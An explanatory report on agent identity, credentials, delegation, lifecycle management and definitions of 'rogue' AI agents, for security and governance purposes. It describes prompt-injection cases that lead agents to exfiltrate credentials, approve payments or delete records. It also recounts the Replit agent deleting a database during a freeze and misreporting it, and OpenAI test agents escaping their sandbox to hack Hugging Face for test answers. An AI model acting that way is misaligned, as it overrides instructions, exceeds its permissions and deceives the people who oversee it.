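# How organisations find and stop AI agents that exceed their boundaries

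## How AI agents get access to an organisation's systems

An AI agent is software in which a language model repeatedly chooses actions, which tools carry out. Organisations use agents to write code, sort mail and process invoices, and this work requires access to the same mailboxes, databases and business systems that an employee would use. Someone gives the agent that access by issuing it credentials (passwords, keys or digital passes). If the agent does something that the people responsible for it did not intend, those credentials limit the damage it can do, and system logs of their use provide much of the evidence that it happened.

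### The loop

*Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) gives a working definition of an agent as software that connects to a language model, runs a loop that turns the model's output into actions, and has tools for acting on its surroundings, such as a command line, the file system or a browser. A chatbot, by contrast, only produces text. The definition covers both commercial coding assistants and home-made scripts of a few dozen lines, and both turn up on workplace computers.

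A developer gives the model a list of tools and describes the inputs that each one accepts. When a task arrives, the model replies with either ordinary text or a structured request to run a particular tool on particular inputs. The program around the model runs the tool and adds the result to the conversation for the model to read. This cycle repeats until the model makes no more requests. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own." The developer's own code usually runs the tools, although Anthropic runs a few, such as web search, on its servers.

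The model doesn't need a password because the program around it holds the credentials and uses them to execute the model's requests. The receiving system gets an ordinary software call, which doesn't have to show that a language model chose it. Developers can control what the model does by inserting code between its request and the tool's execution that refuses the request, checks with a person or writes a log entry.

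In practice, credentials sometimes end up in the text the model reads, and then the separation fails. In *The Agent Identity Problem*, Valenzuela describes an attack that depends on this. An agent receives a contract to summarise, which contains hidden instructions to collect all the credentials in the conversation and post them to a web address. The user gets an ordinary summary and suspects nothing.

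### One invoice, two identities

Microsoft sells an agent for processing suppliers' invoices, the Payables Agent, as part of its accounting software Business Central. According to Microsoft's *FAQ for Payables Agent*, the agent watches a mailbox for PDF invoices and extracts the amounts and line items. It looks for the supplier by registration number, then by similar name and address, and if both fail it uses a model to search past transactions. It suggests a ledger account for each line and writes a draft. A person has to approve the draft before it becomes an invoice, as well as any new supplier. Microsoft scheduled a later feature, which matches invoices against purchase orders and records of goods received, for public preview in January 2026.

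Microsoft's Payables Agent works under two identities. According to Microsoft's *Set up Payables Agent*, it runs in the background under the identity of whoever switched it on, who needs full access to the relevant mailbox. Inside the accounting software, the agent has its own user account. Its default permissions cover only the data, pages and actions that invoice processing requires, and the audit trail records every action under the agent's name. An auditor would therefore find the agent easily in the accounting records, but one who started from the mailbox would presumably find the employee who switched it on.

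Microsoft made those choices for its customers, but a company that builds its own invoice agent has to make them itself, and it could easily end up using four kinds of credential in a single task.

### Four sources of authority

Suppose the home-built agent begins by fetching a delivery note from a supplier's web portal, in a browser where an accounts clerk has already signed in. The agent is using the clerk's session, so it can do anything the clerk can do on the portal, and the portal's log shows only the clerk's name. An agent that runs on the clerk's laptop also gets access to the clerk's files and programs. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, a standards body, reports that services often log the calls an agent makes on a user's behalf exactly as they would log the user's own. South also points out that agents which operate a browser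 or a screen bypass the controls that organisations attach to their APIs, the interfaces through which programs normally call one another.

Next the agent reads the clerk's mail using a delegated grant under OAuth, a standard that lets a user authorise a program without giving it a password. The clerk consents to a stated set of permissions, and an authorisation server issues the program a credential for them. The program can then do only what both the grant and the clerk's own access allow. In Microsoft's example, a program with delegated permission to read all files can read only the files that the user, Tom, can read. The log entry carries the user's name. Microsoft lists these background sign-ins as user sign-ins because a client program makes them on the user's behalf, renewing the credential without prompting the user. The logs can therefore show the clerk signing in when the clerk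 is not at work. A detailed log also names the program, and some newer credentials record the delegation explicitly.

To look up the purchase order, the agent signs in with a service account, which belongs to software rather than a person. Google Cloud's *Best practices for managing service account keys* explains that the account has no password, so the program signs a request with a private key and receives a short-lived credential that carries the account's identity. Anyone else who obtains the key can do the same. The equivalent in Microsoft's cloud is a service principal, which Microsoft says signs in with its own secret or certificate, without a user.

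A permission can give a program more access when the program isn't acting for a user. When the program acted on Tom's behalf, the permission to read all files let it open Tom's files. A program that holds the same permission in its own right can open every file in the organisation, so Microsoft allows only administrators to grant it that way.

The log identifies a service account by the account's own name. Google Cloud's audit log, for example, has a field for the caller's email address, and service accounts have email addresses. The weakness is that several programs can share one account. Google Cloud's *Example logs for service accounts* notes that programs on a virtual machine that use Google's standard software libraries automatically sign in with the service account an administrator attached to that machine. If the invoice agent and a nightly backup script both run this way on the same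 machine, the log records their actions under the same name.

Google and Microsoft offer partial remedies. When a person or program uses temporary credentials to act as a service account, most Google Cloud services log both identities. Microsoft has added a field to its logs that marks an identity as an agent's, whether the agent appears as an application, a service principal or a user account. But this works only if somebody has set the agent up with one of Microsoft's agent identities. An agent that a developer runs under an ordinary service principal would presumably be marked "notAgentic", as a backup script would be.

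The last credential is an API key, a long string that a program includes with each request. Programs commonly use one to call a language model, and the invoice agent uses one here to send the invoice text. Google Cloud's *Manage API keys* explains that a standard key ties a request to a project for billing and quotas but does not identify any account, so the access-control system has no account whose rights it can check. Google Cloud's *Why and when to use API keys* likewise says that keys identify the calling project but not the calling user. The log shows the project's name, so several programs that share a standard key look like one. Google also offers keys that an administrator can bind to a service account, which partly solves this problem.

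### Access tokens and model tokens

The word "token" has two unrelated meanings in this field, and both matter for finding agents.

An access token is a credential that shows a service that its holder is allowed to act. The invoice agent presents one to the mail service each time it opens the clerk's inbox. Many tokens work for anyone who presents them. Valenzuela, who works on threat research at the security company Arctic Wolf, stresses that a thief with one needs no password and faces no second login check.

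A model token is the unit of text that a language model reads or writes, often a short word or a piece of a longer one. Providers bill by the number of model tokens, and "token use" means the consumption of them. Before the Payables Agent asks a model to match invoice lines to ledger accounts, it measures the list of accounts. If the list is longer than 20,000 model tokens, the agent skips the call and notifies a person, according to Microsoft's documentation. An agent stuck in a loop can use millions of model tokens without accessing anything it shouldn't, whereas a stolen access token lets an intruder in and may cost nothing.

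### What passes through a gateway

Many organisations route their programs' calls to model providers through a gateway, a server that can log, limit or block those calls. Canale and Soulis list Cloudflare AI Gateway and Portkey among the hosted gateways, and LiteLLM as one that organisations run themselves.

A gateway is a good place to monitor an agent because every turn of the loop sends text to the model and brings text back. The gateway can record which key the call used, which model answered, how many model tokens the exchange used, and the text itself, including the actions the model requested and the results the program reported. Someone who monitors only the network sees just an encrypted connection to an address, often one that unrelated services share.

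However, the action itself takes place outside the gateway. A gateway's log may contain a request to create a draft invoice for 4,000 euros, followed by a message that the draft exists. To confirm that it does, the organisation has to check the accounting system's own records.

The gateway doesn't log model calls that bypass it, and bypassing it is easy. Canale and Soulis observe that most agent software lets its user redirect model calls by editing one setting. They also point to programs such as Ollama, which run a model on the user's laptop and send no traffic to an outside provider. An organisation can force most traffic through its gateway by blocking direct connections to the big providers, but calls to a local model will still bypass it.

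### What an MCP server adds

The gateway sits between the agent and the model. Increasingly, an MCP server sits between the agent and its tools. This is a program that offers tools or data to agents through the Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic published in November 2024. The purchasing department might run one with a tool called "find order", which any agent that supports the protocol could use without custom code.

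Whose authority an MCP server uses depends largely on where the server runs. An agent can start one as a subprocess on the user's own computer. Canale and Soulis, citing the protocol's documentation, note that such a server runs with the permissions of the user's account. It takes any further credentials from the machine's settings, and the protocol's authorisation rules do not apply to it.

A remote MCP server, which the agent reaches over the web, can require an OAuth access token, although Model Context Protocol documentation makes authorisation optional. If a server supports authorisation, the Model Context Protocol (2026) specification requires it to check that the authorisation server issued the token for that particular MCP server. According to a Zuplo glossary, the MCP server also must not forward the agent's token to the system behind it.

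The MCP server therefore needs a second credential to query the purchasing system. When South wrote in October 2025, the protocol had not fully standardised this step, and developers often built their own solutions. One option is to use a single service account for all callers, but the purchasing system then logs that account's name for every query, and only the MCP server's log can connect a query to the invoice agent or the clerk. For older systems, South recommends adding a checkpoint that inspects an agent's detailed credential and exchanges it for the plain API key the system expects. Here again, the details are kept only in the intermediary's records, in this case the checkpoint's.

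The protocol's latest version, announced in July 2026, makes the traffic easier to monitor. Each request now carries the name and version of the client program, and requests over the web put the tool's name in a header, the part of a message that intermediate servers read first (Model Context Protocol, 2026). An organisation can therefore meter or refuse calls to a given tool without opening the message body. The client program fills in its own name, so the name alone doesn't prove which program sent the request. The release also dropped the session identifier, so anyone grouping the calls from one task now has to link them by other means.

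### Which agents exist, what each may do, what each is doing

An organisation therefore needs to know which agents it has, what each may do, and what each is doing. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) set out a similar agenda in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology that covers identification, authorisation, delegation and logging. Valenzuela advises organisations to build an inventory of their agents first, then write down each agent's permitted actions before it goes into service, and then learn what its normal behaviour looks like.

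Of the two invoice agents, the Payables Agent is easy to find because it is listed on a page called "Agents" in the accounting software. The home-built agent is hard to find if nobody put it in the organisation's registry of approved agents, because it is a script that uses a clerk's browser.

An agent's permissions can differ from its intended scope. For example, an agent that only needs to read PDF invoices doesn't need full access to a mailbox. An organisation can narrow the permissions to fit the job, as Microsoft roughly did for the accounting side of the Payables Agent. This is harder when an agent has a less clearly defined task. Booth and colleagues ask the public how to give an agent the least privilege it needs when nobody can fully predict its actions at deployment, but they don't offer an answer.

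An organisation has to piece together records from several systems to see what an agent is doing. When the home-built agent handles an invoice, the supplier's portal logs the agent as the clerk, the mail service logs it as the clerk and perhaps also as the program, the purchasing system logs it as a service account, and the model provider logs it as a project. None of these records alone shows that one agent handled the whole invoice.

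## What counts as a rogue agent

A rogue agent is one that acts outside its intended scope, which is what the people responsible for it meant it to do. The cause can be anything, including an attack, an ambiguous instruction or a malfunction. Polymer, which sells data-protection software, uses the same criterion. To apply it, an organisation needs to know the intended scope, because even a complete record of an agent's actions would not show whether the agent was supposed to take them. Other writers define "rogue" by motive or origin, so two people can agree on everything an agent did and still disagree about whether it went rogue.

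### Rogue, shadow, orphaned, runaway, compromised

A shadow agent is an AI agent that runs in an organisation without anyone having registered or approved it. OWASP (2025), a nonprofit that publishes widely used security guidance, quotes Keren Katz of the security company Tenable as saying that companies are exposed to attacks on agents "often without realizing that agents are running".

An orphaned agent still has working credentials but no longer has an owner, the named person who answers for it, perhaps because the developer who built it has left. Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Security When Authorization Outlives Intent* separates whether a credential is valid from whether anything should still be using it. Software can check that an orphaned agent's credentials are valid, but nobody is left to decide whether the agent should still be using them.

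A runaway agent keeps consuming resources without useful progress, for instance by retrying a call that always fails. Usage varies here too. Alderson's *The first known runaway AI agent* applies the word to the OpenAI agent that broke into another company in July 2026, although that agent was making progress.

An agent is compromised when an attacker has gained control of its instructions, components or credentials. NHIMG describes a finance agent that approves payments outside company policy because someone has planted misleading text in the material it reads. The agent still passes the standard authorisation checks. Cloud Security Alliance's *Governing Non-Human Identities in Agentic Systems* describes a compromised security agent that uses its legitimate permissions to delete every log entry about a particular internet address, which hides the intrusion.

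These labels overlap but don't imply one another. An orphaned agent may still be doing what its last owner wanted. A thief who copies an agent's access token can act under the agent's name while the agent works normally. A runaway agent may just be repeating an action its owner requested, in which case it is rogue only if it has passed a limit the owner set.

A registered agent that uses only approved tools can also go rogue. *Rogue agents*, a lesson from Snyk, which sells security software, describes a fictional approved agent called Indexer that reads documents from approved repositories and updates a search index. Indexer processes an old wiki page that recommends broader coverage and describes engagement as the best sign of a document's value. The page contains no command, but the model treats it as guidance for the job. Indexer starts following links to files outside the approved repositories,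 which its read permissions allow. Later it ranks security advisories so low that staff stop finding them.

The home-built invoice agent is the reverse case, since nobody registered it and it may do exactly what the clerk wants.

| | Within intended scope | Outside intended scope |
|---|---|---|
| **Registered** | Microsoft's Payables Agent drafts an invoice and waits for a person to approve it. | Snyk's fictional Indexer opens files outside its approved repositories. |
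| **Not registered** | A clerk's home-built script matches invoices to purchase orders, as the clerk wants. | The same script follows hidden instructions in a supplier's PDF and forwards the clerk's mail to a stranger. |

The bottom row depends on whose intentions count. The clerk is the only person responsible for the script, so its intended scope is whatever the clerk meant it to do. The employer may have banned such scripts for a good reason, such as keeping invoices from an outside model provider, but then the clerk has broken the rule, not the script. If the employer's wishes defined the scope, every shadow agent would be rogue, and the word would no longer distinguish a useful script that needs registering from one that is leaking mail.

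Some people use "rogue" to mean "unauthorised". Network engineers call a wireless access point that somebody has plugged in without permission a rogue access point, whatever it does. The security company Alice comes fairly close to this usage for agents, counting both agents that attackers have compromised and agents that someone has introduced into the ecosystem. But Alice also requires the agent to deviate from its intended role, so an unregistered agent that does its job wouldn't qualify. Trend Micro's *Rogue AI Part 4* instead sorts cases by cause and intent, separating accidental from malicious rogue AI, and *Rogue AI Part 3* describes a "subverted" kind, which attackers produce by means such as poisoned data.

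Counting unregistered agents is different from counting rogue ones. Some of the unregistered agents found in a scan may be operating within their boundaries, and a complete registry may still include several rogue agents.

### Permissions, instructions and intentions

An agent can cross three boundaries: what its credentials permit, what its instructions say and what its owner intended. Software can mechanically check only the first.

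Sotiropoulos (2026), in *Agentic Security*, gives the example of an agent with a tool that accepts requests in ordinary language, such as "clean old items and provide a summary". An attacker supplies text that leads the agent to classify valid records as old, and the agent deletes them.

The database can check the agent's permissions without help. It receives an account name, an action and a record, and looks up whether that account may delete that record. It doesn't check the reason for the deletion. Here the deletion is allowed because the agent's job includes deleting things.

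Checking the instruction is harder because someone has to interpret "old". The owner could replace the word with a rule the database could check, such as that nobody has opened the record for two years. But this amounts to adding another permission, and it still doesn't match what the owner intended. A customer with a ten-year warranty might not get in touch for five years, and the owner would be dismayed to lose that record because nobody thought to make an exception for warranties.

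Snyk proposes to narrow the gap with a manifest, a machine-readable file that lists an agent's expected inputs, tool use and outputs. A manifest that named Indexer's approved repositories would have stopped it from opening the linked files, even though its read permissions covered them. The manifest would not have stopped the bad rankings because, as Snyk concedes, a harmful relevance score has the same structure as a useful one. Snyk also says most teams have never written a specification of intent for any system.

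An organisation can have a second AI agent judge whether the first one's actions fit its purpose. That judgement can be wrong, and Snyk warns that these watchdog agents can drift too.

Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI* says that a system can work as designed and still take steps that a person would be unlikely to approve, because its boundaries were unclear or its permissions too broad.

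### OWASP's definition

The best-known attempt to standardise the term is the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, a list of risks that OWASP published on 9 December 2025 after consulting more than 100 experts. "Rogue Agents" is the tenth entry (ASI10). Sotiropoulos, who co-leads the list, reproduces OWASP's summary in slides marked "Release Candidate": "Compromised or malicious agents deviate from intended goals, collude, self-replicate, or hijack workflows", and so become insider threats. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide* prints the same wording.

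OWASP lists "Identity and Privilege Abuse" separately, as ASI03. According to the summary, loosely defined permissions and delegation between running agents can let one agent gain extra privileges or pose as another. It may do so with credentials left in a cache, a role it has inherited or access that nobody meant to delegate. In an example from Sotiropoulos, a coding assistant holds a powerful credential for GitHub, a site where developers store code. When the assistant hands a task to a less privileged agent, the credential leaks to that agent. An attacker then sends the agent a request, and it makes a private repository public. Security engineers call such an agent a confused deputy. OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025) explains the term as an agent that has more privileges than its user and is tricked into misusing them.

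In the GitHub example, the problem is the leaked credential, since the request would have failed without it. A rogue agent in OWASP's sense needs no extra authority. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI10* explains that the entry covers an agent's behaviour after it begins to diverge, even if the cause was an intrusion that belongs under another entry. Tighter permissions would fix the GitHub case, but they would only limit the damage from an agent like Indexer, which must be able to rank documents.

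*OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario) doesn't keep the two entries fully apart. Under ASI03, it states that leaked credentials let agents operate "far beyond their intended scope". By the scope criterion, those agents are also rogue. It seems best to treat the entries as describing two aspects of an incident: how the agent got its authority and what it did with it.

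Sources also disagree about whether ASI10 requires an attacker or bad intent. The phrase "compromised or malicious" suggests that it needs one or the other. But Sotiropoulos and colleagues also describe the entry in terms of misalignment and self-directed action, and Microsoft's paraphrase includes agents that merely drift. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* refers to "compromised or misaligned" agents that act maliciously. Indusface's *OWASP Top 10 Agentic AI* describes ASI10 as misalignment that develops without an attacker. Zealynx's *OWASP ASI10 Rogue Agents* argues that malice is unnecessary because an agent may do what its incentives reward. For example, it may skip verification if the runtime rewards speed.

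Most of these interpretations come from vendors, and the list helps them sell products. Still, the broader reading fits OWASP's example for the entry, an incident at Replit that involved no attacker.

### The Replit deletion

Replit is a service whose AI agent writes and runs software for its users. Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was trying it out in July 2025. According to *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, he had worked with the agent for nine days on a front end for a database of business contacts and then told it to freeze the code. Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database, called it a catastrophic failure* (2025) reports that the agent nevertheless deleted the live database, which held data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. Lemkin had also given it a standing instruction to "always show all proposed changes before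 implementing", according to his screenshots, quoted in SFist's *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data, Then Hallucinates a Cover-Up* (2025).

Nearly all of this comes from Lemkin's own posts, and The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) presents the deletion as his claim. The agent's widely quoted explanation that it had "panicked" is even weaker evidence, because a model generated it in reply to Lemkin's questions. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* reproduces one exchange in which he asked whether it had deleted the entire database "without permission". That wording made a confession likely, whatever had caused the agent to run the command.

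If Lemkin's account is right, the agent was rogue. The deletion went through, so the agent's credentials evidently permitted it. But Lemkin had told the agent to change nothing and to show him any changes beforehand, and he obviously didn't intend to lose the data. It makes no difference that he had chosen the agent and was working with it every day. The freeze on changes was apparently only an instruction. If it had removed the agent's write access to the live database, the database would have rejected the command.

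The agent's motive is much less clear. Lemkin accused it of covering up the deletion with fabricated reports and data. Sotiropoulos attributes the accusation that it "hid it and lied about it" to Replit's chief executive, although SFist traces the cover-up claim to Lemkin. The agent also told Lemkin that it couldn't reverse the deletion. This was wrong. Replit recovered the data, and The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database* points out that Replit's documentation describes a rollback that includes database changes. The false answer might have been concealment or the kind of confident mistake that language models often make. Sotiropoulos warns against a "Terminator" reading of deceptive behaviour and cites an OpenAI paper that links hallucinations to an emphasis on supplying answers.

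If "rogue" required malice, nobody could settle the Replit case on this evidence. Defining it by intended scope avoids that problem, but it also counts ordinary malfunctions. Snyk compares rogue agents to Knight Capital's trading system, which ran dormant code from 2003 after a faulty software deployment in 2012 and lost $440 million in 45 minutes. Every trade was valid, there was no attacker, and most people would call the failure a bug. An AI agent that did the same would be rogue by the scope criterion, and so would one that deleted a single wrong file, so organisations have to rate the seriousness of each case separately.

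### The dispute over OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to get the hidden answers to the test. Much of the press called them rogue. Newport's *Did OpenAI's New Model Go Rogue?* collects some of this coverage, including a line from The Hill that the agents "went rogue". Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* quotes two experts who disagree about the word.

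Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, said that the agent had found its way out by cheating but had not gone rogue: "It was asked to do something, and it did it." His argument depends on the assumptions that an agent goes rogue only if it runs amok or abandons its assigned task, and that breaking into Hugging Face was a way of doing that task.

Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, said that the agent was "definitely rogue" because an assigned task had turned into something clearly unintended. He defines rogue behaviour as going far beyond what the developer intended, whether or not the model has developed malicious goals. He also questions whether the agent simply did what it was told, because he considers an attack on an outside firm "definitely on the list of not okay" methods.

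So the two men use different definitions, and they also disagree about what OpenAI had asked for. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit known software flaws, and it had loosened the safeguards that normally block dangerous hacking. That gives Woodward some support, because OpenAI did want the agents to attack software. But the company had also meant to isolate the test environment, which implies that the attacks should have stayed inside it.

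Evidence from the later investigation favours Hobbhahn. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that the agents often recognised that hacking real companies had nothing to do with their assignment, and that most continued anyway. One wrote that an "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope", then reasoned that the task was impossible, that its peers were using such exploits and that they should continue. This reasoning shows that the agents could work out the boundary from the information they had, even though it can't prove what OpenAI intended. It is therefore hard to maintain that they merely did as asked. Woodward could still reply that they crossed the boundary to finish the task, which isn't what he means by "rogue".

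Hobbhahn's definition also has a weakness, because people can call almost any bad result unintended once they have seen it. If an invoice agent drafts a payment to a supplier that goes bankrupt the next day, nobody wanted that outcome, but the agent has stayed within its scope. The limit has to exist before the agent acts, even if the owner never stated it but obviously would have if asked. Lemkin had put his limits in writing, and OpenAI's attempt to isolate the environment shows the limit it intended.

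CovertSwarm's *The OpenAI agent didn't "go rogue". The containment failed* rejects the word "rogue" for a different reason, which is that the operator failed to contain the agent. This argument is mainly about blame, and it's compatible with Hobbhahn's view, since an agent can still exceed its scope when its operator fails to contain it. OpenAI acknowledged that it needed to strengthen both its model's alignment and its protections and monitoring during tests, in a statement quoted by Scientific American (2026).

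In *Rogue Agents*, Rebholz calls the whole debate semantic. He writes for Evoke Security, which sells monitoring for agents. He proposes rating each action on four scales: whether the agent is still pursuing its task and obeying instructions (mission), whether its approach is reasonable (method), the reason for the action (motive) and how much harm could follow (magnitude). In his view, OpenAI's agent "went rogue while staying on mission". The scales help describe the disagreement between Woodward and Hobbhahn, because Woodward is judging the mission and Hobbhahn mostly the method.

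However, the ratings still depend on a view of what the owner intended. Rebholz rates the agent's escape from the test environment, through a previously unknown software flaw, as only "debatable" in method, and he would respond by nudging the agent towards a better path. He would alert a person when the agent took over an outside company's code-testing service, and block it only when it got into Hugging Face. If OpenAI meant to keep the agent inside the test environment, the agent was already rogue when it left, two steps before Rebholz would have blocked it.

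## Agent identities from registration to removal

Organisations can notice an agent outside its intended scope by tracking its identity, much as they have tracked employees' accounts for decades. Somebody updates a record whenever an employee joins, changes jobs, gains or loses access, or leaves, and identity management for agents copies this routine. Most of the anomalies it can expose are mismatches between two records, such as when the owner listed in an agent registry is no longer on the staff list.

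Agents often don't go through the usual registration and removal process. Pankit Desai, who runs the security company Sequretek, points out in PCQuest's *From human users to AI agents* that a developer can create, change and delete an agent inside a business application without involving the central identity system.

*Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026), a preprint, lists 37 kinds of risk and proposes a "machine identity governance taxonomy" with six areas of control: the identity lifecycle, authentication, access, accountability, the supply chain and the conflicting laws of different countries. It says machine identities outnumber human ones by more than 80 to 1, and in one place gives a ratio as high as 144 to 1. But machine identities include service accounts, API tokens and devices, so these ratios are a poor guide to the number of agents. The paper's main example of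 harm is the CrowdStrike outage of 2024, where it blames "a single ungoverned automated agent" for losses of $5.4 to $10 billion. A faulty update to security software caused the outage, not an AI agent. The taxonomy is more useful as a checklist than as evidence of how often agents cause trouble.

### Registration and credentials

Suppose the company decides to officially adopt the home-built invoice agent its clerk uses. Someone enters it in the registry with an owner, a purpose ("match supplier invoices to purchase orders and draft them for approval") and the permissions it needs. South argues that an agent's identity should also include its underlying model, version and capabilities, so that services can consider the risk when granting access. A new model can change how an agent behaves while its account stays the same.

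A registry immediately shows which agents have no listed owner. It can also reveal an active account that matches no entry, and the organisation then has to find out what is using the account.

When an administrator issues credentials, the record should tie each one to a single agent and give its expiry date. If the logs then show one key in use on two machines at once, either the agent has a legitimate second copy or another program is using its key. In Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (2026), Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, describes a case that is harder to spot. Some organisations keep credentials away from their agents by having a proxy attach them to each outgoing request. If the proxy uses one shared credential, all the agents behind it look identical in the logs.

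NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from August 2026, warns that people often leave static API keys unprotected in configuration files and logs. One remedy is to issue short-lived credentials to a particular running program. SPIFFE, a framework for this, gives a program a cryptographic identity that the system renews automatically. South notes that SPIFFE depends on controlling the infrastructure where the program runs, so it wouldn't help a supplier's portal recognise the company's invoice agent. Another remedy is to bind an access token to a private key, which the program must use to sign its requests, so that a thief who copies only the token can't use it.

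An access token's short lifetime can be misleading. An agent whose access token expires in an hour may also hold a refresh token, which Thakker calls "a long-lived secret by another name", and use it to obtain new access tokens.

### Delegation

The invoice agent reads the clerk's mailbox, so it needs authority from the clerk as well as an identity of its own. A single credential can name both. South points to the "act" claim (short for "actor") in JSON Web Tokens, a common format for access tokens. Such a token contains a list of labelled statements, called claims, and the issuer's digital signature. The relevant claims for the invoice agent might look like this:

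```
{
  "sub": "clerk@company.example",
  "act": { "sub": "invoice-agent" },
  "aud": "mail-service",
  "scope": "mail.read"
}
```

The first "sub", for subject, is the person whose authority the token carries. The "sub" inside "act" is the agent using that authority. The "aud" claim identifies the service that should accept the token, and "scope" lists what the token permits, which may be more than the agent's owner intended.

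To get this token, the agent sends the authorisation server one credential that represents the clerk and another that proves its own identity. The server checks both and issues a token that combines them. The mail service verifies the signature and can then log both names. If the invoice agent hands part of the job to another agent, the underlying standard, RFC 8693, allows one "act" claim inside another, with the current actor outermost.

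Thakker recommends allowing an agent to do only what it and its user are each permitted to do, as in an ordinary OAuth grant. The "act" claim doesn't enforce this by itself. A mail service that ignores the claim will treat the token as the clerk's own and probably log only the clerk's name.

With both names in the log, an auditor can compare each action with the record of who delegated what to which agent. This exposes agents acting for people who never consented or have since withdrawn consent. But the token doesn't show whether the clerk asked for a particular action, since the clerk may have consented months before the agent took it.

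On the supplier's portal, by contrast, the agent uses the clerk's session. The portal identifies that session by a browser cookie, so it logs the agent's actions under the clerk's name and gives the agent all the clerk's permissions. It also can't end the agent's access without ending the clerk's session.

The company also loses non-repudiation, the ability to prove that a particular person authorised an action. If somebody changes the company's delivery address through the portal, the clerk can blame the agent, and the company cannot tell from the portal's log whether the clerk is right.

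Even proper delegation usually assumes one user per agent. South reports that no popular protocol supports an agent that works for a team whose members have different permissions. An agent in a shared purchasing channel might therefore answer a junior clerk's question with prices that only the head of purchasing may see.

### Changes, reviews and new owners

Agents' permissions change as people give them more work. A change record should show who asked for the new permission, who approved it and when. Comparing these records with the permissions each system actually holds exposes access that nobody approved. It also shows slow growth, such as five small additions in a year that each seemed sensible when approved.

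An agent's abilities can grow without a change to its accounts, for example when a developer connects it to another MCP server. Booth and colleagues ask how an organisation should judge the sensitivity of data that an agent combines from several sources, and whether the user is entitled to see the combined answer. A permission record for each source wouldn't be enough to decide either question.

The logs also show which permissions an agent hasn't used. These are good candidates for removal, since they mostly help an attacker or a confused agent. But an agent may need some permissions only rarely. The invoice agent might reopen a closed accounting period only in January, so a June report on permissions unused for 90 days would list that permission as unnecessary.

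Kurtz and Krawiecka prefer that agents have no standing permissions. Instead, the system grants access for a particular task and withdraws it when the task ends. Each grant creates a record, and the organisation can examine the request before the agent acts. NIST says this kind of just-in-time access is not yet in general use.

Many organisations also ask owners to confirm periodically that an agent still needs its access. Each review record contains a name, a date and a decision, so it's clear which owners haven't replied. The records may also show that a manager approved sixty agents in two minutes, too quickly to have checked each one. NIST describes a similar problem while agents are working, when people who get too many approval requests start to click "allow" by reflex.

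An agent needs a new owner when the old one leaves or changes jobs. Surace, a commentator quoted in Enterprise Security Tech, says that "Every agent should have a human owner" who signs off on what it can do. The transfer record should name both people and show that the new owner accepted. Comparing the registry with the staff list every night will find owners who have left the company, but not those who moved to another department and forgot the agent exists. South recommends automating transfers and not tying an agent's management too closely to one user's work.

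### Removal and the SCIM proposal

Companies already automate much of this for people through SCIM (System for Cross-domain Identity Management), a standard set of web requests for creating, updating and deleting accounts. When the personnel department records that an employee has left, the company's identity system can send each connected application a SCIM request to delete that person's account.

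South describes a draft extension that would add agents through a new type of record, AgenticIdentity, with its own attributes, owners and group memberships. The company could then create the invoice agent's account in the purchasing system, change its groups and later delete it, using the same process as for an employee. A shared format would also help because companies such as Microsoft and Okta sell their own agent identity systems, which South says have limited ability to work together. South called the extension experimental in October 2025.

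Under the proposal, removing an agent means sending a SCIM DELETE request for its AgenticIdentity record. South stresses that revoking the agent's current credentials isn't enough, because the identity and its permissions would remain, and somebody could issue new credentials for that identity. The deletion has to reach every connected system, but in practice it can't work in systems that don't support the extension, such as a supplier's portal with no record of the agent.

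Booth and colleagues note that SCIM provides neither authentication nor authorisation. After an agent's record is deleted, an application needs its own way to reject an access token that it accepted a minute earlier, and a copied API key may have no connection to the deleted record.

A record of an agent's removal is useful because any later activity under that identity is suspicious. The company doesn't need a baseline of normal behaviour to recognise this, as it would with a large download or a busy night. South wants deletion to purge the identity permanently, but a company that also erased the registry entry could not tell whose identifier it was if it later appeared in a log. It makes sense to delete the agent's access everywhere but archive its name, owner and date of removal.

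### The owner leaves

Suppose a developer called Ruth wrote the invoice agent and became its owner. The agent has a service account for the purchasing system, mailbox access delegated by the clerk, and an API key for the model. Ruth leaves the company in May 2026, and the agent keeps running.

| Date in 2026 | What happens | What the check finds |
|---|---|---|
| 12 January | Ruth registers the agent. | The registry entry is complete. |
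| 15 May | Ruth leaves, and the company disables her accounts. | The process for departing staff misses the agent, because the service account isn't one of Ruth's accounts. |
| 16 May | A nightly program compares agents' owners with the staff list. | It catches the missing owner if the entry contains Ruth's staff number. It misses if the entry says "Finance Systems". |
| 18 May | The agent processes Monday's invoices. | The access checks miss the problem, because every credential is valid. |
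| 8 June | The company begins to require two approvers for invoices above 10,000 euros. The agent still asks for one. | The access checks miss this too, because the agent's permissions haven't changed. |
| 30 June | The quarterly review sends a request to Ruth's closed mailbox. | The review catches the problem if silence suspends the agent. It misses if silence leaves the access in place. |
| 1 July | A report lists permissions unused for 90 days. | It finds that the agent doesn't need to edit supplier records, but not that its owner has left. |
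| 14 September | An auditor asks about the single approvals. The finance department takes over the agent and removes it. | The service account stops working, but nobody revokes the API key. |
| 16 September | The model provider's records show new calls with the agent's key. | The comparison with the removal date catches a forgotten copy on Ruth's test server. |

If the checks on 16 May and 30 June both miss the agent, it is orphaned for four months. From 8 June it is arguably also rogue, because the finance department no longer wants large invoices to go to a single approver. The agent's instructions, permissions and behaviour stay the same, and the person who would have updated it has left.

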